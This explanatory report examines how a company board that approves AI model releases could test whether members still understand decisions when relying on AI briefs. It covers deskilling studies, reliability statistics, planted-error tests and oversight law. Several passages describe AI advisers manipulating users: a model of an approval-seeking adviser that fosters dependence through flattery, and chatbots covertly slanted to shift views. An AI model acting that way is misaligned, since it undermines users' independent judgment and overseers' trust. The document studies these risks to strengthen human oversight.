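The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This left 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the other group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6.

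In all three experiments, people who had just lost access to the AI did worse than people who never had it, which is a negative skilling effect. But Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Participants also faced no penalty for wrong answers, and those who lost the AI skipped more often, which suggests that some of them had lost patience more than ability. A board member who has to defend a vote has more reason to keep trying than these participants did.

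Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a longer experiment, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on mathematics practice than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, these students did not recognise that their performance had fallen. A board that asked its members whether the AI was weakening their understanding might be falsely reassured too.

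*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Between the first session and the last, accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points, almost entirely because participants failed to spot fakes.

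However, participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before using the chatbot. That score fell by only 6.8 points, and the change could have been chance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Tiredness or temporary reliance on the chatbot would explain the larger fall at the end of a session better than a lasting loss of skill. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so even the larger fall could reflect boredom or harder items.

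Testers should therefore hold the board's unaided test before members use the AI that day. If they also want to know how members would cope with a sudden system failure, they can hold a second test right after a session with the AI and report the two scores separately.

### Where people kept or gained skill

Some people have used AI without any clear loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the assistant gave a complete answer only to participants who explicitly asked for one. People who had practised fractions with it got 62% of the unaided test right, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 58% lower odds of a correct answer to 51% higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out harm.

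Other participants received feedback after each practice problem on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice on the next problem. This feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by about half. The evidence is promising but not firm, because the researchers tested for effects in one direction only and both confidence intervals extend to no effect. People who received only the feedback got 67% right, about the same as people without AI, so the feedback seems to have preserved skill without adding to it. A points scheme that rewarded participants for asking for less help did not improve their test scores.

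These experiments suggest that the kind of help matters more than whether people have an AI at all. Bastani and colleagues gave a third group of students a version of GPT-4 that offered hints instead of answers. This group did even better in practice than the group with unrestricted access, and largely avoided the loss on the exam. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who said they used the AI mainly for hints later got 76% right, almost the same as those who never had it, while those who said they used it mainly for answers got 65%. Wu and colleagues found that people improved more if they worked on a puzzle longer before asking for help. After accounting for that time, the researchers found that the number of requests made no clear difference. The last two studies provide weaker evidence than Bastani's because participants chose how to use the AI, and people who like to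 think things through may learn more anyway.

These findings give the board another reason to have members write down their own view before they open the brief. After each rehearsal, the board can also tell members how they used the AI, for example that they read the recommendation before the evidence in three cases out of four.

There is some evidence that people learn better with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with polyp-detecting AI to others trained conventionally, and reports that the AI-trained group did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result. The result also concerns beginners, who may learn from a tool that shows them what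 to look for, so it need not conflict with a decline among experts who stop looking for polyps themselves.

Research on older tools also gives reason to doubt that decline is inevitable. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although failing memory may itself lead people to give up technology. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might be different because it takes over composing an argument, while a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, but they treat this as an open question.

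Aviation is probably a closer comparison for a board. According to research that Margondai and colleagues cite, automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A board member likewise needs to keep predicting, finding weak points and revising plans, so unaided tests should concentrate on those abilities. No study has followed people who make a few strategic decisions a year. They get little practice even without AI, so they may have less skill to lose but also fewer chances to rebuild it.

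### Changes in views

A member's views can change over a year of AI briefs even if their skill does not. Suppose a member used to think a 2% chance of a serious incident was too high for a release and now accepts 5%. If the member can still predict what each change in the evidence would do, they have lost no skill. Their threshold may have changed because they learned something, or because the AI's arguments gradually persuaded them.

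Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can move people in this way without their noticing. They built a chatbot platform and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight more weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

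The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in that group had seen basic income mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. If the covert persuasion affected only the other 60%, it moved them by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small. A board's briefs would provide far more opportunities, because every brief is about the decision itself.

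Another experiment in the same study is therefore more relevant to the board. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced account or, without telling them, a more positive one. The positive version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about half the immediate effect of the open conversation about basic income, even though this chatbot was only slanted. Members' views about acceptable risk may be firmer than the public's views about social media, but members also discuss risk with the AI much more often.

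The designers can track members' views separately from their skill by asking the same few questions at every test, such as what chance of a serious incident would make them refuse a release. The answers are not scored as right or wrong. Instead, the testers check whether they have moved towards whatever the briefs have favoured, and compare members with the managers who work without AI, since an incident in the news could change views in both groups. They should also ask any member whose view has changed why it did. A member who cites a new test result has probably learned something, while one who can only repeat the brief's argument may have drifted.

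### Why short trials can miss long-run effects

In most of these studies the AI behaved the same way throughout, but an AI system's best strategy may depend on how long it expects to advise someone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of an adviser that maximizes approval. In each round, the adviser gives either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that encourages the user to depend on it, for instance through flattery. Approval rises as the user comes to rely on the adviser, so encouraging dependence gives up some approval now for more later.

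In Oberman's example, encouraging dependence costs 0.1 units of approval now. If the user doesn't yet rely on the adviser, it raises the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval to every later round. The adviser counts each round as worth 5% less than the one before. If they will have 15 rounds together, 14 remain after the first, and the investment returns:

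0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

Over 15 rounds, the gain from encouraging dependence is smaller than the loss, so the best policy is to give the most helpful answer every time. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, which makes encouraging dependence in the first round the better policy. A 15-round trial would therefore not reveal that the same adviser would encourage dependence over 16 rounds.

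The harm does not jump at 16 rounds. When the interaction lasts that long, the adviser encourages dependence only once, and the user follows its advice 1% of the time. When the interaction has no foreseeable end, the same calculation leads the adviser to keep encouraging dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. Oberman's model also covers growing reliance but not loss of skill. It assumes an adviser that plans ahead for approval, and it is not evidence that any current system does so. Its practical lesson is that a trial should last as long as the relationship it represents and use the same memory settings. At one brief per decision, a board that makes four decisions a year would take four years to reach the sixteenth round. If each conversation with the AI counts as a round, members could reach it in a week.

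People's habits can also change slowly. A member may check every figure in the first few briefs, find them all correct, and stop checking in the second year. A trial that ended after three months would record only the period when the member was still checking.

### Keeping the series comparable

Over several years, almost everything about the board's tests will change. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed for the whole trial. They acknowledge that large language models don't fit this assumption, because their long answers depend on the user's questions and the models can adapt to the user over time. The designers can't prevent these changes, but they can measure many of them separately.

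Each test needs a new case, which may be harder or easier than the last. To estimate the difference, managers who work without AI can take both cases, half of them in each order so that practice favours neither case. Suppose the members average 62 on the first case and 56 on the second, while these managers average 60 and 55. The second case is then about five points harder, so the members' real decline is closer to one point than to six.

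When the company switches to a new model, the designers can have both models write a brief for the same rehearsal case and randomly give each member one of the two. The difference in scores shows how much of any change in aided performance comes from the new model. The provider may retire the old model, so the designers should save several of its briefs in advance. Scores on the unaided tests don't depend on which model wrote the day's brief, so they are the steadiest part of the series. They can still depend on the AI that members have been using, so the designers should record the model, its memory settings and the number of briefs each member has read. After a major upgrade, members may have to learn again when to trust the AI, so the designers should look for a new period of habituation.

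The company should avoid changing the model and the format of its briefs in the same quarter. If it introduces a new model and a shorter brief together and scores fall, nobody will be able to tell which change caused the drop.

The designers should track each board member as well as the average, and report changes only for people who took both tests. They should test new members before their first brief and again when they first use the AI. If the board already uses AI, these two scores are its closest approximation to measuring understanding before any assistance and at first use. Members who leave should take a final test so that the results include anyone who left because they were struggling.

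Raters can become stricter or more lenient over time, so each year the designers should mix a few old transcripts in with the new ones, without telling the raters which are which. If last year's answers now score four points lower than they did then, a four-point fall in the board's results is not evidence that its members understand less.

The tests also give the board practice. A board that explains and defends its decisions several times a year may keep skills it would lose without the tests. Its scores would then reflect both AI use and regular testing, so a company that stopped testing because the scores looked good could no longer rely on them.

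## How much a few decisions can show

If the board rehearses four decisions a year and each rehearsal brief contains two planted errors, each member has eight chances a year to find an error. Eight results are enough to judge a member only if luck explains little of the difference between members' scores.

### How many errors make a score reliable

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 for how reliability changes with the length of a test:

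*new reliability* = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of the present test, and *k* is the new test's length divided by the present test's length. At the airport that tested its screeners with false threats, about 100 false threats per person gave a reliability of 0.7. A test with ten events is a tenth as long, so its reliability would be 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.19. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum for judging individuals, would take about 171 events.

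| Planted errors per member | Reliability | Chance that the higher scorer of two members is really better | Time needed at eight errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 63% | 1 year |
| 10 | 0.19 | 64% | 15 months |
| 40 | 0.48 | 74% | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.70 | 82% | 12½ years |
| 171 | 0.80 | 85% | 21 years |

The third column assumes that skill and luck both follow bell curves, and it ignores ties. A year of planted errors would pick the better member only 13 percentage points more often than a coin toss.

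The airport figure may not apply to briefs. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted their data well, but they cite an earlier study in which false-threat scores were reliable for checked baggage and not for cabin baggage. Reliability also depends on how much people differ, so if board members vary more in skill than trained screeners do, fewer errors would be enough for a reliable score.

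Medical exams are a closer comparison, because they test how people handle a whole case. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results of 439 Korean students who each worked through eight simulated cases. Examiners scored about 20 items per case, and reliability was about 0.7. Based on the first day's figures, four such cases would give a reliability of 0.55. With only five items per case, as on the board's scoring sheet, four cases would give 0.34.

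Four cases could never give a reliability above 0.69, however many items each had, because a student who does well on one case may do badly on the next. Park and colleagues suggest adding items first, which is cheaper than adding cases. But by their figures, doubling the items would raise reliability from 0.71 to 0.76, while doubling the cases would raise it to 0.83.

### What a perfect score proves

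A member who finds all three errors in a brief may still be a poor reader. Someone who finds only 37% of errors on average would find three out of three about one time in twenty, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. This 37% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the member's rate of finding errors. For a perfect score on *n* errors, the bound is the *n*th root of 0.05.

| Score | Lowest true detection rate it fits |
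|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 37% |
| 8 out of 8 | 69% |
| 10 out of 10 | 74% |
| 9 out of 10 | 61% |
| 29 out of 29 | 90% |

The usual formula for error bars fails here because it multiplies the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones. After a perfect score, the margin of error is therefore zero, even if the test had only three questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper about testing language models, recommends other methods for small samples, including Bayesian intervals. If testers start by treating every detection rate as equally likely, the Bayesian lower bound is 47% for three out of three and 76% for ten out of ten. The choice of method moves the bound by ten points with three results but changes it very little with ten. In a safety test, it makes sense to report the more cautious figure.

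A clean record of real decisions proves even less, because serious incidents are rare. Twenty releases without an incident are consistent with an incident rate as high as 14%.

This difficulty also affects surgeons, who have far more cases than boards. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined the death rates that England's health service had begun to publish for individual surgeons. The median colon-cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. With that many operations, the published figures would identify only about one in five surgeons whose true death rate was three times the national rate. Across six kinds of operation, the audits had rated all but one surgeon acceptable. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a normal result is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. They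 recommend judging individual surgeons on common outcomes and analysing rare ones mainly by hospital.

### Why ten judgements are not ten observations

The board can follow the first half of that advice by scoring claims and predictions instead of votes. If each member marks 15 claims in each of four briefs a year, the testers get 60 judgements per member, compared with four votes. This assumes that judging claims draws on the same understanding as making the decision.

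Sixty judgements also contain less information than sixty independent ones would. A member who thinks the 90% catch rate applies equally to long tasks will get several related claims wrong because of one misunderstanding. A member who reads a brief late at night may do badly on all of it, and one who has just found an error will probably read the next page more suspiciously.

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard correction for results that come in clusters:

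*effective number* = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*)

Here *m* is the number of judgements in a cluster, and the intraclass correlation (*ICC*) measures how alike those judgements are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Nobody has measured this correlation for briefs. If it were 0.3, ten judgements would count as 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand would count as about 3.3.

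What counts as a cluster depends on what the testers want to know. If they want to estimate Ada's skill, her answers should be similar because they all reflect that skill, and only the extra similarity within a brief or a sitting is a problem. But all of her answers form one cluster when the testers want to know how well board members in general read AI briefs, and from ten of those answers they learn much more about Ada than about anyone else.

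### Getting more from four decisions a year

One way to reduce clustering is to use many short cases. Medical schools do this with script concordance tests, in which test takers judge how a new fact changes their view of a case. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, report that 20 cases with 60 questions fit into an hour and give a reliability above 0.75. In a board version, a member considering the three-month trial might learn that staff passed 49 of 50 hourly checks in under half a minute, then rate whether the trial now looks much worse, worse, the same, better or much better. The most popular answer among a panel of experts earns one mark, and other answers earn a fraction based on how many experts chose them.

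These tests assume that people who judge single facts well also judge whole decisions well, including whether the board is voting on the right question. Fournier and colleagues also recommend at least 15 panel members for important exams, and that many may be hard to find in a small industry.

**Pooling members' results.** Nine members with eight planted errors each produce 72 results a year. These describe the board much better than eight results describe one person, provided the testers want an average and accept that it may hide a weak member. If everyone reads the same four briefs, however, one unusually easy brief will raise all nine scores. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* proves more generally that when the same people respond to the same small set of materials, adding people improves the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling, which may be low. The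 designers should therefore plant different errors in different members' copies, and write more briefs if they can.

**Pooling organisations.** Five AI developers with similar boards could share their cases and test 45 people. This would show how hard each case is and how much members differ, but it would not make any one member's score more precise. The developers could also estimate the test's reliability, for which Naqvi and colleagues give about 30 people as a rule of thumb. They would have to assume that their boards do similar work with similar briefs. They would also have to trust one another with evidence of their weaknesses and keep the answer keys secret.

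Thirty employees could work through each case before or after the board does. If 27 of them find an error that the chair misses, the miss is more worrying than if only ten had found it. But employees may know the technology better than board members, and they don't have to answer for the decision, so their average can't replace the board's.

Adding a rehearsal every month would give each member 24 planted errors a year, or 100 in about four years. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend this kind of research, which makes many observations of a few people. Vision scientists often publish results from two or three observers, and the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how forgetting proceeds by testing only himself. But these researchers had precise measurements and a great many trials, and a board has neither. Monthly practice may also raise members' scores.

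Smith and Little's more useful idea for a board is to treat each person as a separate repetition of the experiment. Suppose all nine members find a smaller share of the omissions than of the wrong figures. If omissions and wrong figures were equally hard to find, and ties were impossible, this would happen once in 512 times. Each member is compared only with themselves, so differences in skill between members don't matter. The designers would still need several errors of each kind, since one very obscure omission could produce the whole result.

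Partial pooling is a statistical method that combines a member's own results with the board's average. An example from Stan, a statistical software project, uses 18 baseball players' first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had a hit in 18 of his 45, a rate of 0.40, while the players' average was 0.27. The model estimated his true rate at 0.32, and his rate over the rest of the season was 0.35. Estimating each player's rate from his own results alone gave the worst predictions of the approaches compared.

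A simple version for the board weights a member's own result by the test's reliability and gives the remaining weight to the board's average. If members vary as much as the airport's screeners did, the weight for a test with eight errors is 0.16. Suppose the board finds 60% of errors on average. The estimate is then 66% for a member who found all eight and 56% for one who found three.

This method can hide the board member with the most serious problem. Someone who found none of the eight would get an estimate of 51%, although a person with a true rate above 31% would miss all eight less than one time in twenty. The estimate is too high because the model assumes that everyone belongs to one group whose members differ only modestly. Even with data on 18 baseball players, it was very uncertain whether the group average should count as much as 25 extra turns at bat or more than 200, and nine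 board members would provide less information. Testers should check each member's raw results for signs of serious failure before using a model to refine the estimates.

### Finding gaps and ranking people

A board usually needs to know whether any of its members has misunderstood the decision, and in what way, rather than how they rank against each other. Fournier and colleagues point out that these two purposes call for different tests. A test for ranking people should consist of questions of medium difficulty, which spread the scores out. A test for finding weaknesses should include many questions that most people can answer, because a wrong answer to one of these is a clear warning. If all nine members correctly explain why the 90% catch rate is a poor guide to long tasks, the question doesn't help rank them, but the board learns that none of them has misunderstood that point.

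Small samples can reveal gross failures. Suppose testers plant eight errors a year, and a competent member finds 80% of them while a member who barely checks the brief finds 20%. If the testers follow up on anyone who finds three or fewer, they will catch the careless member 94% of the time and wrongly flag a competent one 1% of the time. With nine competent members, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9%. These figures assume that the errors are independent and equally hard to find. A year with unusually hard cases would produce more false alarms, so a low score should lead to another test or an interview, not a penalty.

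They can also show which part of a case people have not grasped. If seven of nine members can't say what the handovers mean for the trial, at least 45% of similar readers would probably fail too, and the problem may be in the brief. A single answer can be enough to show what one member has misunderstood. If Ben explains that monitoring will catch nine in ten unwanted actions in four-hour tasks because it caught nine in ten overall, the testers have found a specific mistake and can confirm it with a follow-up question. A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding, because it covers only the point the testers asked about.

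Small changes in one member's detection rate would take too long to detect. By Naqvi and colleagues' formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, would take about 1,090 planted errors before the change and as many after it. At eight errors a year, each half of the comparison would take about 136 years.

Comparing two formats for the brief is easier because the testers can pool results from all nine members, but a year's 72 results still give only 36 for each format. Even if all the results were independent, they would be just enough to detect a difference as large as 80% versus 50%. The testers would usually miss a smaller difference, and if chance made one look large enough to be statistically significant, the board would overestimate how much the better format helped.

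## Choosing measures for rare governance decisions

A board that makes four decisions a year will never have enough results to rank its members, so it should favour measures that are useful with only a few. It must also consider how much of members' time a measure takes and how easily they could score well without understanding the decision.

### The five measures compared

The hours in the table are rough estimates for one member over a year. They leave out the work of writing the cases.

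| Measure | Does it need an answer key? | How many results does it need? | Hours per member | Can it touch a live decision? | How could members game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong advice | Yes, an option that experts reject | Six cases per member for a rough score | 12 | No | Easily, by rejecting every brief, unless the cases are balanced |
| Planted errors | Yes, but the designers create it when they plant the error | Eight per member to find careless readers, more than 100 to rank people | 6 | Only with safeguards that few boards could provide | Fairly easily, by learning the errors from a colleague |
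| Reliance | Yes for over-reliance, no for a record of who changed their mind | About 90 for the whole board | 2 to record views, 5 more for test questions | Yes, for recording views | Easily, by writing a vague first view |
| Unaided explanation and defence | Only for the prediction questions | One session can expose a misunderstanding | 2 to 4 | Yes | With difficulty, by rehearsing follow-up questions |
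| Repeated tests over time | Same as the test that the board repeats | Several years of results, and a comparison group | 3 | No | By practising just before the test |

The unaided defence should come first. It is the only measure that can reveal a specific misunderstanding of a real decision in time to correct it, and it takes a single session. Recording members' views before they read the brief ranks second because it takes so little effort. This record doesn't measure understanding, but without it nobody can tell later whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

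Planted errors rank third. They take more time and can be used only in rehearsals, but scoring them depends less on raters' opinions than marking a defence does. A yearly session without the AI ranks fourth because it will show little for several years, though a board that delays it will have no early results to compare with later ones. Deliberately wrong advice ranks last because it needs the most cases and each case yields only a vote.

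Others could reasonably rank wrong-advice tests first, since these most directly address the worry that a board will approve something reckless because an AI brief recommended it. Ranking the defence higher assumes that members who can defend a decision would also notice a bad recommendation, and nobody has shown this for people who make such decisions. If five developers pooled their boards, they would have enough members to make wrong-advice tests and reliance ratios more informative. A regulator that distrusted the company's choice of raters might prefer planted errors, and someone who thinks boards should usually defer to AI would care most about whether members know when not to.

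### Errors in live briefs

Board members expect errors in a rehearsal, so only a planted error in a live brief could test how carefully they normally read. Airports routinely test screeners with false threats during live work, but the screeners know this happens, and the system reveals each false threat before the passenger's bag moves on. A board would have to provide the same protections over days or weeks, for a document that many people read and keep.

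Board members could consent at the start of the year, without knowing which briefs would contain an error. Medical researchers have used advance consent successfully. In a 2010 study by Saul Weiner and colleagues, actors posing as patients visited 111 physicians who had agreed to take part. The physicians made no errors in 73% of straightforward visits, but in only 22% of those where something in the patient's life, such as losing a job, called for a different plan. Advance consent therefore doesn't necessarily make a test too easy. But the actors weren't ill, so a physician's mistake harmed nobody, whereas a board's live decision has real consequences.

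Whoever plants an error would have to correct it before the decision is final, and preferably before members start discussing the brief, because one member's mistake can spread to the rest. Even a prompt correction may not fully work. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which attributed the fire to paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later report said the closet had been empty, but many readers still used the cylinders to explain the fire.

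Planting errors in live briefs could damage trust, and that damage could be worse than any single error. If a brief reports that monitoring caught only 40% of unwanted actions in long tasks, every member needs to take the figure seriously, but members who know that the company sometimes plants errors may assume that this is one of them. Staff can also resent being deceived. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy tested its employees' caution with an email about a fake $650 holiday bonus, and later had to apologise.

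A planted error also puts a false statement in the company's official record. Regulators or courts may later read the brief to find out what the board knew. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff. That protection would be harder to apply to a report that staff had deliberately falsified, even if someone corrected it a day later.

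The board would learn very little by taking these risks. One planted error in each live brief would give four results per member a year, and by the airport's figures, a score based on those results would have a reliability of about 0.09.

A board that still wanted a live test would need written consent from every member, and any planted error would have to be too small to change the recommendation. Someone outside the briefing team would need to hold a sealed list of the errors and correct them before discussion began. The corrected brief would replace the original in the record, with a note explaining why. The board should never use live tests in urgent decisions or plant a wrong recommendation in a live brief.

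Rehearsal avoids nearly all of this, and real mistakes can make it more realistic. The AI reviewers that check each live brief will find errors that nobody planted. Staff should correct these errors before members see the brief, but the designers can keep the uncorrected draft, change its names and figures, and use it in a rehearsal some months later.

### How other fields test for rare emergencies

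Airline pilots and nuclear operators may never face the emergency they train for, so their regulators rely on simulators. Under the standard US rules, an airline captain takes a proficiency check every year, and either another check or simulator training about six months later. US reactor operators take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. These professionals accept regular testing as a condition of their licence, but board members have no such licence.

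Simulator tests can overestimate the ability of people who know what is coming. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events that their regular tests always include, such as an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when the events came in the familiar way, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. They had practised responding to these events but had little practice in recognising them.

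The same problem appeared in a study at the Halden research simulator in Norway, where 14 licensed crews dealt with a ruptured tube in a reactor's steam generator. In a simple version, all but one crew isolated the damaged generator in time. When another fault hid the usual radiation readings, only half did. A board's rehearsals should therefore vary where the problem lies, and designers should give more weight to a member's first encounter with a kind of flaw than to the fifth.

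Pilots and reactor operators also have written procedures for most emergencies, so examiners know what a good response looks like. Financial regulators preparing for the collapse of a large bank are closer to the board's position. In October 2014, the heads of the US and British finance ministries and central banks met in Washington to rehearse such a collapse. The meeting shows that senior people will make time for an exercise, but the authorities published no scores, so outsiders can't tell what it revealed about anyone's understanding.

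Real bank failures don't clearly show whether this preparation works, either. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready for winding it down, but arranged for UBS to take it over instead. They may have judged the circumstances correctly or lacked confidence in the plan. A rehearsal that covers only one plan can't show how leaders would choose between alternatives, so the board's cases should always leave the choice open.

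### What current rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for effective human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers do these things. Its one numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

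Article 14 does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems in use before those dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that briefs a company's board on model releases doesn't appear to fall into either category, so Article 14 probably won't bind the invented board even then.

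Covered companies will have to decide what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Researchers could instead run experiments, watching overseers work and recording whether they catch bad outputs. Checklists are cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while experiments need specialists and their results may not carry over to another setting. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best option.

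One suggestion is that an auditor could use experiments when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would be a poor rule for a board, because the checklist will nearly always give a clear result. Every member will have attended the training and signed the form, whether or not they understood the last decision.

A European standard may eventually require more. Companies that follow the EU's official standards for the Act are presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft standard on human oversight, includes a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". The clause is less than a page long, so it is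 unlikely to set out a detailed test. DIN lists 7 October 2026 as the end of the public comment period, and the final text may differ.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closer to asking for a measurement. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and to report test results to senior management. It also expects a test plan with a sample size and target accuracy rates, though these seem to concern the AI's errors more than the reviewer's. One optional step is "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information. In another document, the ICO treats a job rejection as a solely automated decision if a manager merely rubber-stamps it.

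The ICO's rules cover decisions about individuals, such as job applicants, which are usually numerous. A tester can add one fake applicant to hundreds of real ones without harming anyone, but a board that makes four decisions a year would notice a fake one. An override log, like a count of agreements, doesn't show whether anyone checked the advice. In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) directs federal agencies to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact AI", but this covers only the government's own use. None of these rules would require the hypothetical board to measure what its members understand.

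### A one-year programme for the board

The programme uses the four highest-ranked measures and takes 13 hours of each member's time. People outside the team that produces the briefs should run it.

| Part | When | Hours per member | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| View recorded before the brief | Before each of the four decisions | 2 | Nobody marks the view, but the designers score the forecast when it resolves |
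| Unaided defence | Within two days of each vote | 2 | Two outside raters who don't know whose transcript they are marking |
| Two rehearsals with planted errors | March and September | 6 | The same raters, using the answer key |
| Session without the AI | November | 3 | The same raters, using the answer key |

Staff give members two pages of test results, written without AI and without a recommendation. Each member has half an hour to read them and write down the option they favour, the probability they give to one outcome the company can later check, and one fact that would change their mind. The designers lock these answers before anyone opens the brief. After the vote, members see how their view changed and say why.

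After the vote, each member defends the decision for half an hour without the brief, in a shorter version of the one-hour session. They spend five minutes explaining their vote, ten answering questions, ten on two changed assumptions, and five on what evidence would reverse the vote. The monitoring engineers and an outside expert write the key for the changed assumptions before the board meets. The defence takes place before the release begins, so the board can still act on what it learns.

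Barrett and colleagues propose three possible verdicts on a decision-maker's understanding: sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, and insufficient. They also want a record that a third party can inspect. The raters can give one of these verdicts on each defence and write a sentence on what the member misunderstood.

**Rehearsals.** Members attend two three-hour rehearsals a year. In each, they work alone in a supervised room on two short briefs with two planted errors each, for a total of eight errors a year. At least half of the errors should be omissions or faulty inferences, since AI reviewers can already find most wrong figures. From the second year, one of the year's four briefs could also recommend an option that the expert panel rejects.

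In November, members take a test without the AI. They get a new case with the evidence but no brief, and answer one question on each of the five capabilities. Managers who work without AI take the same test for comparison. The first year's session only provides a baseline.

Each member sees all their own results. The chair sees every member's results, and another director sees the chair's. The team that writes the briefs learns which points members misunderstood, without names, so it can write more clearly. The company's executives and any outside auditor see results only for the board as a whole. Nobody should use the scores to set pay or decide reappointment, because members would then have a reason to hide what they don't understand.

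The board should agree in advance what each result will lead to.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| One member misunderstands something their vote depends on | Staff explain the point, and the member may change their vote before the release begins |
| Three or more members share a misunderstanding | The release waits while staff correct the brief, and the board votes again |
| A member finds three or fewer of the year's eight planted errors | An interview, and another case within a month |
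| Members usually switch to the AI's option and can't say why | Later briefs present the evidence first and the recommendation last |
| The members' average falls further than the managers' from one November to the next | The board works on more rehearsal cases without a brief |
| Everyone gets full marks | The designers write harder cases |

The threshold of three members is a judgement, and a board that makes more dangerous decisions might choose two. A result can delay a decision, but it should never take away a member's vote. Otherwise, whoever wrote the questions could use a hard one to stop a member who opposed a release from voting. Delays also need a limit, perhaps five working days, and an exception for urgent safety fixes such as replacing a model that attackers are already exploiting.

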